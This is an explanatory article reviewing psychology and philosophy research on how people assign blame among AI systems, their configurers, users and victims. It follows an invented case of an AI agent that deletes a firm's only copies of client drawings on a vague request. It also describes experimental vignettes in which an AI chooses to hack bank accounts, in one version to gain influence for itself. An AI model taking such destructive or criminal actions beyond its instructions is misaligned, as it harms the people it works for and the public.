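# How people assign blame between AI systems, those who configure them, and themselves after failures

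## What does it mean to blame someone, or something, for an AI failure?

When an AI system causes harm, people may blame the system itself, the company that built it, the company that sold it, whoever chose its settings, the person using it, and sometimes the person it harmed. Psychologists study these choices mainly through vignette studies, in which participants read a short invented case and judge the parties in it. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have approached blame through court cases, accident reports and arguments about what moral responsibility requires. The psychologists' experiments record how people assign blame, which may differ from how they ought to assign it.

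### An invented case: the deleted surveys

Ruth owns a surveying firm with six employees. The firm subscribes to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The developer is the large AI company that trained the model, and the deployer is the smaller software company that sells the agent to businesses. Tom, who looks after the firm's computers, is the configurer. He connected the agent to the shared drive and let it read, move and delete everything there, although it only needed to read and move files. The deployer also contributed to the configuration, because its software can require a person to confirm each deletion but ships with that option switched off.

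Some weeks later the user, an office manager named Ana, asks the agent to "clear out the old project stuff". The agent deletes four years of finished surveys, including drawings that a client still needs. The victim is Ruth's firm, which has no other copy because Ruth had turned down a backup service to save money.

An outsider could judge each of these parties in three ways. Causal responsibility is how much a party contributed to the loss, whether or not it did anything wrong. Blame is a judgement that the party did wrong and deserves criticism. Liability is a legal duty to pay or answer for the harm.

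The agent has high causal responsibility because it deleted the files. People can dispute whether it deserves blame. It has no liability because, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, American tort law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. The deletion would not have happened without Ana's request, yet many people would see nothing wrong with what she asked. Ruth's firm may owe its client money for the missing drawings even if nobody there thinks Ruth behaved badly. Some legal rules deliberately separate liability from blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the example of strict liability, under which livestock owners may have to pay for damage their animals do even when the owners are not at fault.

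In one experiment, participants' ratings of causal responsibility differed from their ratings of blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the system 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 for causing the losses and 87 for blame.

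People's judgements of causal responsibility can also differ from calculated values. Douer and Redlich (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation handled this fault so much better than the operator that the best possible operator would have followed it. Under their model, the operator had zero causal responsibility because they made no unique contribution. Managers and other outside observers assigned the operator much more responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame in such a case.

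### The Path Model of Blame

Several of the experiments on AI start from the Path Model of Blame, a theory that the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). They distinguish blame from two of its neighbours. Anger can have any object, including the weather, and needs no justification, so Ruth can swear at her screen without blaming anyone. A judgement of wrongness concerns an act. Blame concerns whoever did the act, and the person who expresses it must be able to back it up. "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why" is an acceptable thing to say in a way that "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" is not. (Philosophers are less settled on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hieronymi, who identifies it primarily with a judgement, with Wallace, who treats it primarily as an emotion.)

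The path begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm. They then ask whether an agent (a person or group) caused it. If not, they may feel angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If so, they ask whether the agent caused it intentionally, and the answer determines what they consider next.

How much people blame an agent for an intended harm depends on the agent's reasons. They assign little blame if the reason was good, such as self-defence, and a great deal if it was bad. Reasons don't matter when the harm was unintended. According to Malle and colleagues, people then blame the agent only if they think it had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. The obligation depends on the agent's role or relationship to the victim, and capacity means being able to foresee the event and physically able to stop it.

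Experiments tested this order in several ways. In one, participants read about a bad event and could ask any questions before deciding who or what was to blame. They asked mostly about causes first. Once they knew that an agent had caused the event, they asked whether the act was intentional, and if it was, they asked about the agent's reasons. When the event was unintended, they often asked whether it could have been prevented, as well as about background details and other people's involvement. When the experimenters offered pieces of information instead, participants preferred the pieces this order predicted, even with only two seconds to accept or refuse.

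Another experiment examined the distinction between intentional and accidental harm. Participants read, for example, that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident, and gave a first judgement of blame. Some then learned Eric's reason for doing it, which meant that he had done it on purpose. Others learned whether he could have prevented it. Those who learned his reason took longer to revise their judgement.

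People follow this order by default, but they skip steps when they already have the answer. Someone who hears that the firm's computer person set the permissions may assume, without thinking about it, that this person had an obligation.

Spellman, replying to Malle and colleagues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, doubted that the steps run in one direction. Judgements of cause and blame may instead influence each other as people imagine how things could have gone otherwise. An earlier experiment on negligence, *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010), also fits the theory poorly. Of the ratings it collected, only those of causal impact predicted blame; controllability and foreseeability did not. It also found that a careless person's causal role reduced the blame on an innocent person, but the innocent person's role did not reduce the blame on the careless one.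 If the same held in Ruth's firm, Tom's mistake would reduce the blame on Ana, but Ana's vague request would not reduce the blame on Tom.

### The parties on the path

Tom did not mean to destroy anything, so the unintended branch applies to him. He had an obligation to prevent the deletion because setting permissions was his job, and much of the capacity to prevent it because he could have withheld one permission. The theory predicts substantial blame, but somewhat less if he could argue that nobody would expect an agent to delete finished work.

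How much Ana is to blame depends on what she knew. If she didn't know that the agent could delete files permanently, she could hardly have foreseen the loss. But if she had seen it delete things before, her vagueness looks careless.

The deployer has a seller's obligation to its customers, and it could easily have prevented the loss by switching on the confirmation step. The developer is less directly involved. It could perhaps have trained the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but it could not have foreseen this folder in this office. Ruth could have prevented the loss by keeping a backup. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she had any obligation to protect her own files from a product she was paying for, and people will disagree about that.

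The agent is the hard case, partly because people can disagree about whether it is a proper target of blame at all. Malle and colleagues hold that such a target must be able to understand and remember norms and change its behaviour in light of them. Someone who thinks software cannot do this will judge only whether the agent caused the loss. Someone who thinks it can must then decide whether the agent acted intentionally, and the same event can be described both ways. The agent selected the delete command, so the deletion was in a sense intentional, but the loss of drawings that a client needed was not. (Carro and Lagnado draw the same line between intending an action and intending its outcome.) A judge who focuses on the deletion will look for the agent's reasons and find that it was trying to do what Ana asked, while one who focuses on the lost drawings will consider whether it should have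 checked with her first. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore blame the agent to quite different degrees.

In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people reason about machines this way. They presented 2,647 participants with a crash in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving taxi hit another car and injured its driver. They varied what participants learned about intention, desire, foreseeability, capability and effort to prevent the crash. Most of this information moved blame in the same direction for the taxi driver and the self-driving taxi. Intention raised blame somewhat more for the human, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 6 for the self-driving taxi. An effort to prevent the crash lowered blame for both.

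Contrary to the theory, participants blamed less capable agents more. The researchers attributed this to their own wording, which described general driving skill rather than the ability to avoid this particular crash. Otherwise, people seem to use much the same considerations when blaming a machine as when blaming a person. Nguyen and colleagues have since presented the steps to mock jurors as yes-or-no questions, and one of their cases involves an AI system that deletes business data.

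### Earlier work on blaming computers

The problem is older than language models. In 1994 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. The first was "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that no single one seems answerable for it. The second was that developers could treat bugs as unavoidable, the third that people could use the computer as a scapegoat, and the fourth that software companies could own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Ruth's case involves at least the first barrier, and also the fourth if the deployer's terms of service exclude liability for lost data.

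Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, examined whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each, using two invented cases. In one, a computer system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a system that rated job seekers rejected a qualified one. Each case had three versions: no human took part, a person with little authority or expertise operated the system, or a qualified person with authority oversaw it. In the radiation case, the operator was a hospital orderly and the overseer was the attending physician.

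Most of the students (83%) thought computers could make decisions (79%) or have intentions (45%). Far fewer (21% on average) consistently blamed the computer for the error. This share did not differ significantly between the versions, but at most six students blamed the computer in any version, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. In the Path Model's terms, they blamed the computer on the basis of causation alone and considered obligation and capacity only for people. Students who did not blame the computer nearly always said that it was not the kind of thing one can blame, which no one said of a person. The sample was small and unusual, and the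 computers of 1995 were very different from an agent that can answer questions about what it did.

When an AI system causes harm, there may be no one who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its best-known name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. As Goetze explains it, a person is morally responsible for an event only if they caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could. With machine learning, the computer does much of its own programming, so people lose control before the system is switched on, and its developers may be unable to predict what it will do in a given situation. The system can't be responsible instead, because it has no intentions or moral understanding. Goetze accepts that there may be no one to blame but argues that computing professionals should take responsibility anyway, much as parents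 apologise and clean up when their small child pours gravy over a cousin.

Matthias's argument concerns who deserves blame, which is a separate question from whether ordinary people see a responsibility gap. Their ratings suggest that they mostly do not.

### How the scale changes the answer

In many experiments, participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so the total is not fixed, and it is usually high. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) gave university students accounts of automation failures and asked how responsible the operators, the developers and the AI were. The three ratings added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson took this as a sign that the students were not wholly rational, which seems too harsh. If two parties could each have prevented a loss alone, it is consistent to hold both fully to blame, because blaming one does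 not leave less blame for the other.

The alternative is to make participants divide a fixed 100% among the parties, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their mock jurors. Courts have good reason to do this, because damages are a fixed sum that has to be paid in full. But each party's share then depends on who else is on the list. Suppose a colleague rates the agent 60, Tom 60 and Ana 30, which gives them shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. If the colleague then learns that other customers had warned the deployer about this fault, and rates the deployer 50, Tom's share falls to 30%, even though neither his conduct nor his rating has changed.

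Choosing between ratings and shares can reverse a finding. The table converts the ratings that Stojilović and colleagues collected for the crash into shares. Participants did not give these shares themselves, and people asked to divide 100% of the blame may divide it differently.

| Party | Self-driving taxi: rating | Share | Human driver: rating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or driver | about 73 | 24% | about 73 | 49% |
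| Programmer | 70.9 | 23% | – | – |
| Taxi company | 68.4 | 22% | 34.8 | 23% |
| Manufacturer | 65.7 | 22% | – | – |
| Driving instructor | – | – | 21.1 | 14% |
| Victim | 26.3 | 9% | 20.9 | 14% |
| Total | about 304 | 100% | about 150 | 100% |

In the ratings, people blamed the self-driving car as much as the human driver. They blamed the taxi company twice as much when it ran a self-driving car, and they also blamed the victim more. As a share of the total blame, though, the car got half as much as the driver, the company's share hardly changed, and the victim's share was smaller. Part of the change comes from the researchers' list, which had five parties for the self-driving car and four for the human driver.

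Results also depend on which word the rating scale uses. Many studies measure "responsibility", which has meant causation, duty, intention or simply blame, depending on the study. Malle and colleagues left it out of their theory as "a hopelessly equivocal concept". They had also found in earlier research that information about intention, foresight and justification affects ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. A high responsibility score for a developer may mean only that participants saw the developer as an important cause.

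### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question "Do people blame AI more than humans?" can mean different things depending on the experiment. One design, used in the crash study, puts an AI system and a human in the same role and compares how much people blame each. Before participants knew the details, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8), but the difference disappeared once they had the details.

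Comparing two parties within one story is a weaker test, because the parties have usually done different things. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. They may have blamed the system more because it was a machine or because it did the hacking. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be the greater cause.

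In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used a different design, keeping one team member human and varying the partner. They told 601 participants about a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had led to complaints of discrimination. One member was a person called Jo, and the other was an AI system or a human colleague. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider, where a higher number meant more for Jo. Jo averaged 64.1 with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human one. Because the slider forces a trade-off, the result could mean that people judged Jo more harshly beside a machine, or that they judged the machine more leniently than a human colleague. Separate ratings for each member could have distinguished these explanations.

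In the same experiment, half the participants imagined being the team member instead of reading about Jo. They took less responsibility than observers gave Jo, rating themselves 55.6 with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. Imagining themselves in the role lowered the team member's score by 8 to 10 points, while having an AI partner instead of a human one raised it by 9 or 10 from either viewpoint. But all the participants were responding to an imagined failure, and their jobs were not at risk. If Ana rates the agent as more responsible than herself after the deletion, she may be going easy on her own conduct or responding to the fact that the agent did the deleting. Her answer alone cannot show whether it matters to her that the agent is a machine.

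## When do people blame the AI system itself?

The amount of blame people put on an AI system varies widely between experiments. In Carro and Lagnado's first bank-hacking study, participants rated the AI 78 out of 100 for blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), participants divided responsibility for other AI failures among the AI and several human parties, and gave the AI only 6 to 10%. The studies' different scales explain part of this gap, and their different stories explain much of the rest. People blame an AI much more when it chose the harmful act itself, and somewhat more when it seems to have a mind.

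### When the AI picks the means

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, which had 50 British and American participants, the user in the bank story asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking. Of the reasons participants gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

The second study varied how much the AI decided, with a separate group of 52 to 56 people for each version. When Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, setting both the goal and the means, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 47.4 and Brown 86.7. When he asked only for money and the AI chose the means, the AI received 73.7 and Brown 49.7. In the last version, Brown told the AI only that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence and that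 it could get the money by hacking. Participants rated the AI 73.2 and Brown 49.4.

The hacking was the same in all three versions of the story, but participants blamed the AI 26 points more when it had chosen the method. They also thought it was better able to foresee the losses (69 versus 52), although it had no extra information.

Participants blamed the AI no more when it chose the goal as well as the means. Carro and Lagnado think people look for the party that acted knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint, and the AI already fitted that description when it chose the means. The wrong in this story is the hacking, and wanting money is not wrong in itself, so it may matter little who chose that goal. Under the Path Model, we would still expect some increase in blame, because an AI that robs a bank to gain influence has a worse reason than one that does it to help a user. Perhaps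 participants thought neither reason came close to excusing the theft. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a difference of about ten points in either direction.

The blame ratings for Brown are harder to explain. Participants blamed him as much for talking about his campaign as for telling an AI to make money quickly. They seem to have been reluctant to excuse the only human in the story.

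The versions differed in wording as well as autonomy. When Brown ordered the hacking, the story described him as "malicious". When he asked only for money, it said that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which comes close to telling participants whom to blame. Ruth would have no such description after her surveys were lost. She would have to work out from Ana's vague request and an empty folder how much the agent had decided on its own.

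### Swapping the human and the AI

In Carro and Lagnado's third study, with 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. The table shows these ratings next to those from the second study, so each row compares a human and an AI that did the same thing.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
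| Asked the other only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Received a request for money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more in every role, by 20 to 40 points. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result by Stuart and Kneer, who told participants about a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. They blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for deciding to use the fertiliser.

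The gap between the human and AI hackers was widest when they followed orders. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy. A person can refuse an order to rob a bank, so someone who obeys probably shares the intention behind it, while an AI seems to have less choice. In an earlier experiment by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, where both parties were human, participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause.

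Perceived autonomy is a weaker explanation for the 20-point gap that remained when the human and the AI had each chosen to hack, because both acted freely in the story. Participants may not have believed that the AI acted freely, or may have thought it lacked something else, such as an understanding of what it was doing to the bank's customers. The swapped stories were also odd, since the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign.

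### Does seeing a mind in the AI add blame?

Mind perception is the main alternative explanation. Psychologists usually divide it into agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Nyilasy and colleagues distinguish mind perception from perceived autonomy because having mental abilities is different from being free to act independently. People might think Ruth's agent is very clever but still see it as tightly constrained by Tom's settings.

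Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But they still held some AI systems morally responsible for harm. Of the AI systems, they held a Tesla Full Self-Driving car most responsible, as much as a chimpanzee but less than a corporation or an adult.

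People generally rated AI systems as more morally responsible when they saw more mind in them, but the two rankings differed. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, ranked first for planning and self-control but fairly low for the capacity to do wrong. A board-game program can't physically injure anyone, so participants may have been thinking about how much harm each system could do.

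Joo tested the link more directly in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as an AI giving high-status staff priority for COVID-19 vaccines. They rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale and divided responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, people assigned about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI and about 3 points less to the company. This was a correlation, so in the other two studies Joo tried to change how much mind people saw in the AI.

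In the second study, one group read about a vaccine-allocating AI called Tay, described as "a tall 30-year-old male" with a dog and a fondness for Star Wars, while another group read about a plain AI program. Some participants read a similar pair of stories about news censorship. The 163 participants rated how much each party was at fault, and their ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Participants in this study had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties.

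| Party | Rating (1–7): plain AI | Rating: humanlike AI | Share of 100%: plain AI | Share: humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31% | 30% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

The humanlike AI got more blame in both studies. When participants divided a fixed total of blame, the company's share fell by 6 percentage points, but the rise in the AI's share meant that some other party's had to fall. When participants rated each party independently, the company's rating rose slightly, by too little to rule out chance. Joo calls the company's loss of blame scapegoating but advises caution, because the result depends on how one measures blame.

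The third study's results are also statistically weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, neither the increase in blame for the AI nor the decrease for the company would have been significant.

These experiments also do not separate mind perception from perceived autonomy. Participants read that Tony could "make intentional decisions", which describes autonomy as much as mind. In the vaccine story, Tay "determined the order" in which staff got their doses, whereas the university used the plain program to determine it, a wording that puts a person in charge.

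In Joo's study, even the humanlike AI received only half as much blame as the programmer. Carro and Lagnado's AI was blamed far more, probably because it chose to commit a crime. Joo's list also included other parties to blame, but this is less likely to explain the difference, since adding a developer to Carro and Lagnado's bank story hardly changed the AI's ratings.

People can also judge a machine more favourably when they see more mind in it. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 young Japanese adults play a money game against a human, a robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, both players chose between asking for more and giving way, and both lost money if both asked for more. All three opponents chose at random in the same proportions. The researchers had invented a high average for past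 players, so that everyone would seem to do badly and no one could tell whose choices were at fault.

Participants who thought the robot was better at planning and acting tended to attribute their low winnings less to the robot and more to themselves. Those who thought it was more capable of feeling held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared for the computer.

The result for planning makes sense if people decide what caused a harm before they consider blame, as in the Path Model. While the cause is unclear, people are unlikely to suspect a capable machine. Once they know that the machine did the harm, they may infer from its capability that it could have avoided doing so. But the sample was small, and the direction of influence is uncertain, because a participant who resented the robot may have credited it with feelings afterwards.

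### Appearance and social identity

A robot's body and behaviour can affect how much people blame it. Kawai and colleagues describe an experiment by Hinds and others in which people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. In another, by Kim and Hinds, people gave more blame and credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

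Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, suspect that a robot's apparent gender also affects how people blame it. Many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women, and journalists have called Amazon's Alexa "hysterical" when it malfunctioned. Stedtler and Leventi worry that people will blame a faulty female robot more harshly if it doesn't behave as they expect a woman to, and then carry the habit over to real women.

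The studies they review make this plausible but don't show it. In one, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. In another, teenagers liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more when it did. Both studies measured liking, and blame can change without liking changing. In Joo's second study, participants blamed the humanlike AI more but liked it no less. An experiment could test the idea directly by having a male and a female robot make the same error and asking participants about blame.

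### A tool that shared responsibility

People can hold an AI partly responsible even when they regard it as a mere tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning device. The device was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

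After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the device had been active than when it had not, and the device 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, an active device lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the device's by 137, so participants gave the device about as much credit as the driver. It made no difference whether the device spoke in a human voice or vibrated the steering wheel. In every version, participants strongly agreed that the device was a tool.

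Longin and colleagues then gave the crash story to another 194 people without describing the device as AI. This time, participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. The AI label therefore seems to matter, but the two studies were run separately, and the second covered only crashes.

The reported differences imply that the active AI device's average rating was below zero, which means that participants on balance disagreed that it was responsible for the crash. They disagreed less firmly than when it was inactive.

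Participants assigned the device 86 points more responsibility for an avoided crash than for an actual one. Longin and colleagues suggest that people see an adviser as more in control when things go well, as earlier research found for human advisers. A simpler reason may be that a warning helps a driver who then avoids a crash, while a device that warns a driver who crashes anyway has still worked, so there is little to blame it for. Testing a device that failed to warn, or gave a false warning, would allow a fairer comparison between credit and blame. However, the simpler reason does not explain why participants judged a driver who crashed after a warning more leniently than one who had no warning, when the warning should have made the driver look worse.

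### Is blaming a machine a mistake?

People do not normally hold tools responsible, so Longin and colleagues' participants may have been inconsistent. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can deserve blame, and whether blaming it could be worthwhile even if it can't.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be morally responsible. On this account, a responsible agent must be able to commit to an action and later stand behind it or disown it. Someone who lies has made such a commitment, but someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has not. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who look at it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer.

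Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. They calculate the probability of each possible next word and sample from the result. Their output can vary between runs, but a random draw is not a decision and does not make the output the model's own.

Keshet is right about randomness, but a defender of AI responsibility need not appeal to it. It is harder to establish that nothing a language model computes means anything to the model. Describing the computation is not enough, because a neuroscientist could also describe a human brain as a mechanism, and Keshet allows that genuine thoughts may have a physical basis. The paper also describes training as next-word prediction with no sampling, but developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs that the model has sampled. Keshet's description therefore leaves out part of how current models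 learn to act, although this does not show that a model owns its actions.

A more modest argument avoids the question of what thoughts are. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, hold that responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends, and that AI systems have none of these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models lack it, however acceptable their moral judgements sound. These models can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of holding to one. This argument seems the better reason to doubt that Ruth's agent deserves blame. The agent could probably explain why deleting a client's only drawings is bad, but that is weak evidence that it cares.

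Altehenger, Menges and Schulte take the opposite view, arguing that an AI's behaviour can show "quality of will", the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses, and that an AI can be blameworthy for it. A self-driving car that endangers pedestrians to get its passengers home sooner might be an example. It is hard to explain, though, why the car's priorities express its own disregard for pedestrians rather than that of the company that trained it.

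In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming an AI system can serve a purpose whether or not the system can deserve it. Blame could not serve as retribution, because it does not hurt an AI, but it could still be a form of protest, just as people protest against dictators who will never hear of it. It can also mark a broken norm. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a customer who condemns it shows everyone in the room that racism is unacceptable and that the people it passed over have support. The robot does not have to understand the blame for it to serve these purposes. They also argue that blaming the robot would not be unfair to it, since blaming the innocent is unfair mainly because it harms them.

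The comparison with the dictator cannot show that it makes sense to protest against something that deserves no blame, because a dictator deserves blame whether or not he hears it. Nobody protests against a hurricane, which deserves none. Altehenger and Menges can reply that their argument covers only systems that act on goals, which a hurricane does not have, and that a goal can be objectionable in itself. But people can object to a car's goals by blaming the company, which can change them.

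Altehenger and Menges also count it as a form of blame when people stop relying on a system that has failed them. This uses the word too broadly, because Ruth might cancel her subscription to the agent for the same reason she would sell an unreliable van, without judging that either had done wrong.

They accept that blaming an AI may let a guilty designer or company off too lightly, but argue that people still have some reason to blame the AI, which other reasons can outweigh. Sometimes no human deserves the blame, and sometimes a victim needs support at once and nobody from the company is there to criticise. Experiments are needed to establish how often blaming an AI actually protects a company, and Joo's experiments showed little sign of this except where the scale forced a trade-off.

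Killoran and Park think blame on AI is also useful as evidence of what failed, even though it is misdirected, and they want institutions to treat it that way. A complaint such as "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system needs explaining, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people have too little control. Calling the AI unethical suggests that its design or use has broken a shared norm. If Ana complained that the agent had given her no chance to stop it, her complaint could lead an investigator directly to the confirmation step that the deployer had left switched off.

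Killoran and Park do not test how reliably such complaints identify the fault. Joo's vaccine story is a reason for caution, because people blamed the AI more when it was described as having a dog and a favourite film, even though it allocated the vaccines in the same way.

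## When a person and a machine share control, which is blamed more?

Many automated systems leave part of the work to a person. A driver may have to watch the road while the car steers, or a judge may have to approve the bail that a program recommends. When something goes wrong, the person and the machine may both have had a chance to prevent it. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which one people blame more, largely because the experiments describe quite different situations.

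### Two drivers in one car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about a car with two drivers. The primary driver drove, while a backup driver watched and had to step in if the primary driver made a mistake. Either one could be a human or a machine. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

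In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. The 786 participants in the first study rated the driver who made the mistake over 60 points more blameworthy than the one who did not. It made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

In other stories, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. This time participants rated humans about 17 points higher than machines. The gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. For the same behaviour, a machine scored 68 when the other driver was also a machine, 57 when it had a human backup, and 53 when it was the backup to a human.

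In a second study, a machine that drove alone scored 76. When a human was the backup, the machine scored 60 and the human about 70. When the human drove and the machine was the backup, the machine scored 49 and the human about 73. The human's score hardly depended on which of them was the backup. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they probably weren't blaming the machine less because they thought it was a weaker driver.

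The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The gap shrank to about 2 points, a difference the researchers did not consider reliable, when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The researchers later presented the crash as a newspaper article and found a gap of about 11 points. In a repeat with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, people still blamed the human more, but by less than 3 points.

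### One driver at a time

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed the machine more. Each story had a single driver, and each participant read only about humans or only about machines. In the first study, 198 people read six stories each about mistakes in either simple or complex driving situations. The second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, such as a stationary vehicle that a driver can pass only by illegally crossing the central line.

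Participants took difficulty into account. In the second study, their average blame rating was 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. They blamed machines slightly more than humans in both novel and complex situations, but the second study was inconclusive for simple ones. The researchers had expected people to make allowances for each kind of driver's weaknesses. A machine can react faster than a person but may struggle with a situation it has never met, so they thought it might get less blame for mistakes in novel situations.

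Participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, so high expectations do not explain this result. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may still hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which partly supports this explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. The finding may also be fragile, since the extra blame for the self-driving taxi discussed earlier disappeared once participants knew the details of the crash.

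Awad and colleagues' findings are compatible with people blaming a lone machine slightly more than a lone human, because a machine driving alone has no human to take some of the blame. In their experiments, adding a human lowered the machine's rating by 11 to 27 points.

### When the machine hands over

Some systems perform most of a task and pass control to a person when they meet something they cannot handle. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied how potential jurors assign fault after such a handoff. Thirty Americans read sixteen reports of crashes that happened after a car's AI told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how much practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were, and whether the crash came almost at once or after half an hour or more.

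Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. The results were similar when 100 meant the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). Avery calls this tendency to blame the human driver "fumble bias".

Another 35 people, in Avery's study, gave much the same answer whether they were asked about cause, blame or legal liability. Carro and Lagnado's participants did distinguish cause from blame, but Avery's group may have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

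The crash reports alone cannot show that people are biased against humans. The human was driving when the car crashed, and people might have blamed a driver who took over from another person just as much. Avery made that comparison in a second experiment, about a court. In it, a judge set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, though $5,000 would have been more usual. He could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Researchers who later audited the court suspected racial bias.

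The judge had followed a recommendation from an AI in one version and from a human expert in the other. The 130 participants assigned blame on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). The average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8, close to an even split, when it was a human, so the judge got more of the blame for following an AI. Like Nyilasy and colleagues' slider, this scale cannot show whether people were harder on the judge or easier on the AI. Awad and colleagues collected separate ratings for the human and the machine, which suggest that people are more lenient towards the machine, at least in cars.

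Avery's explanation is that people look for a party capable of moral judgement and usually find only the human. Participants rated the judge 63 out of 100 for the moral capacity the task required, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Parties with higher ratings also tended to receive more fault. But this analysis combined all three kinds of party, so the AI's low scores for both moral capacity and fault could alone produce the pattern. A stronger test would change how morally capable the AI seemed while keeping its recommendation the same.

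### What could reconcile the findings?

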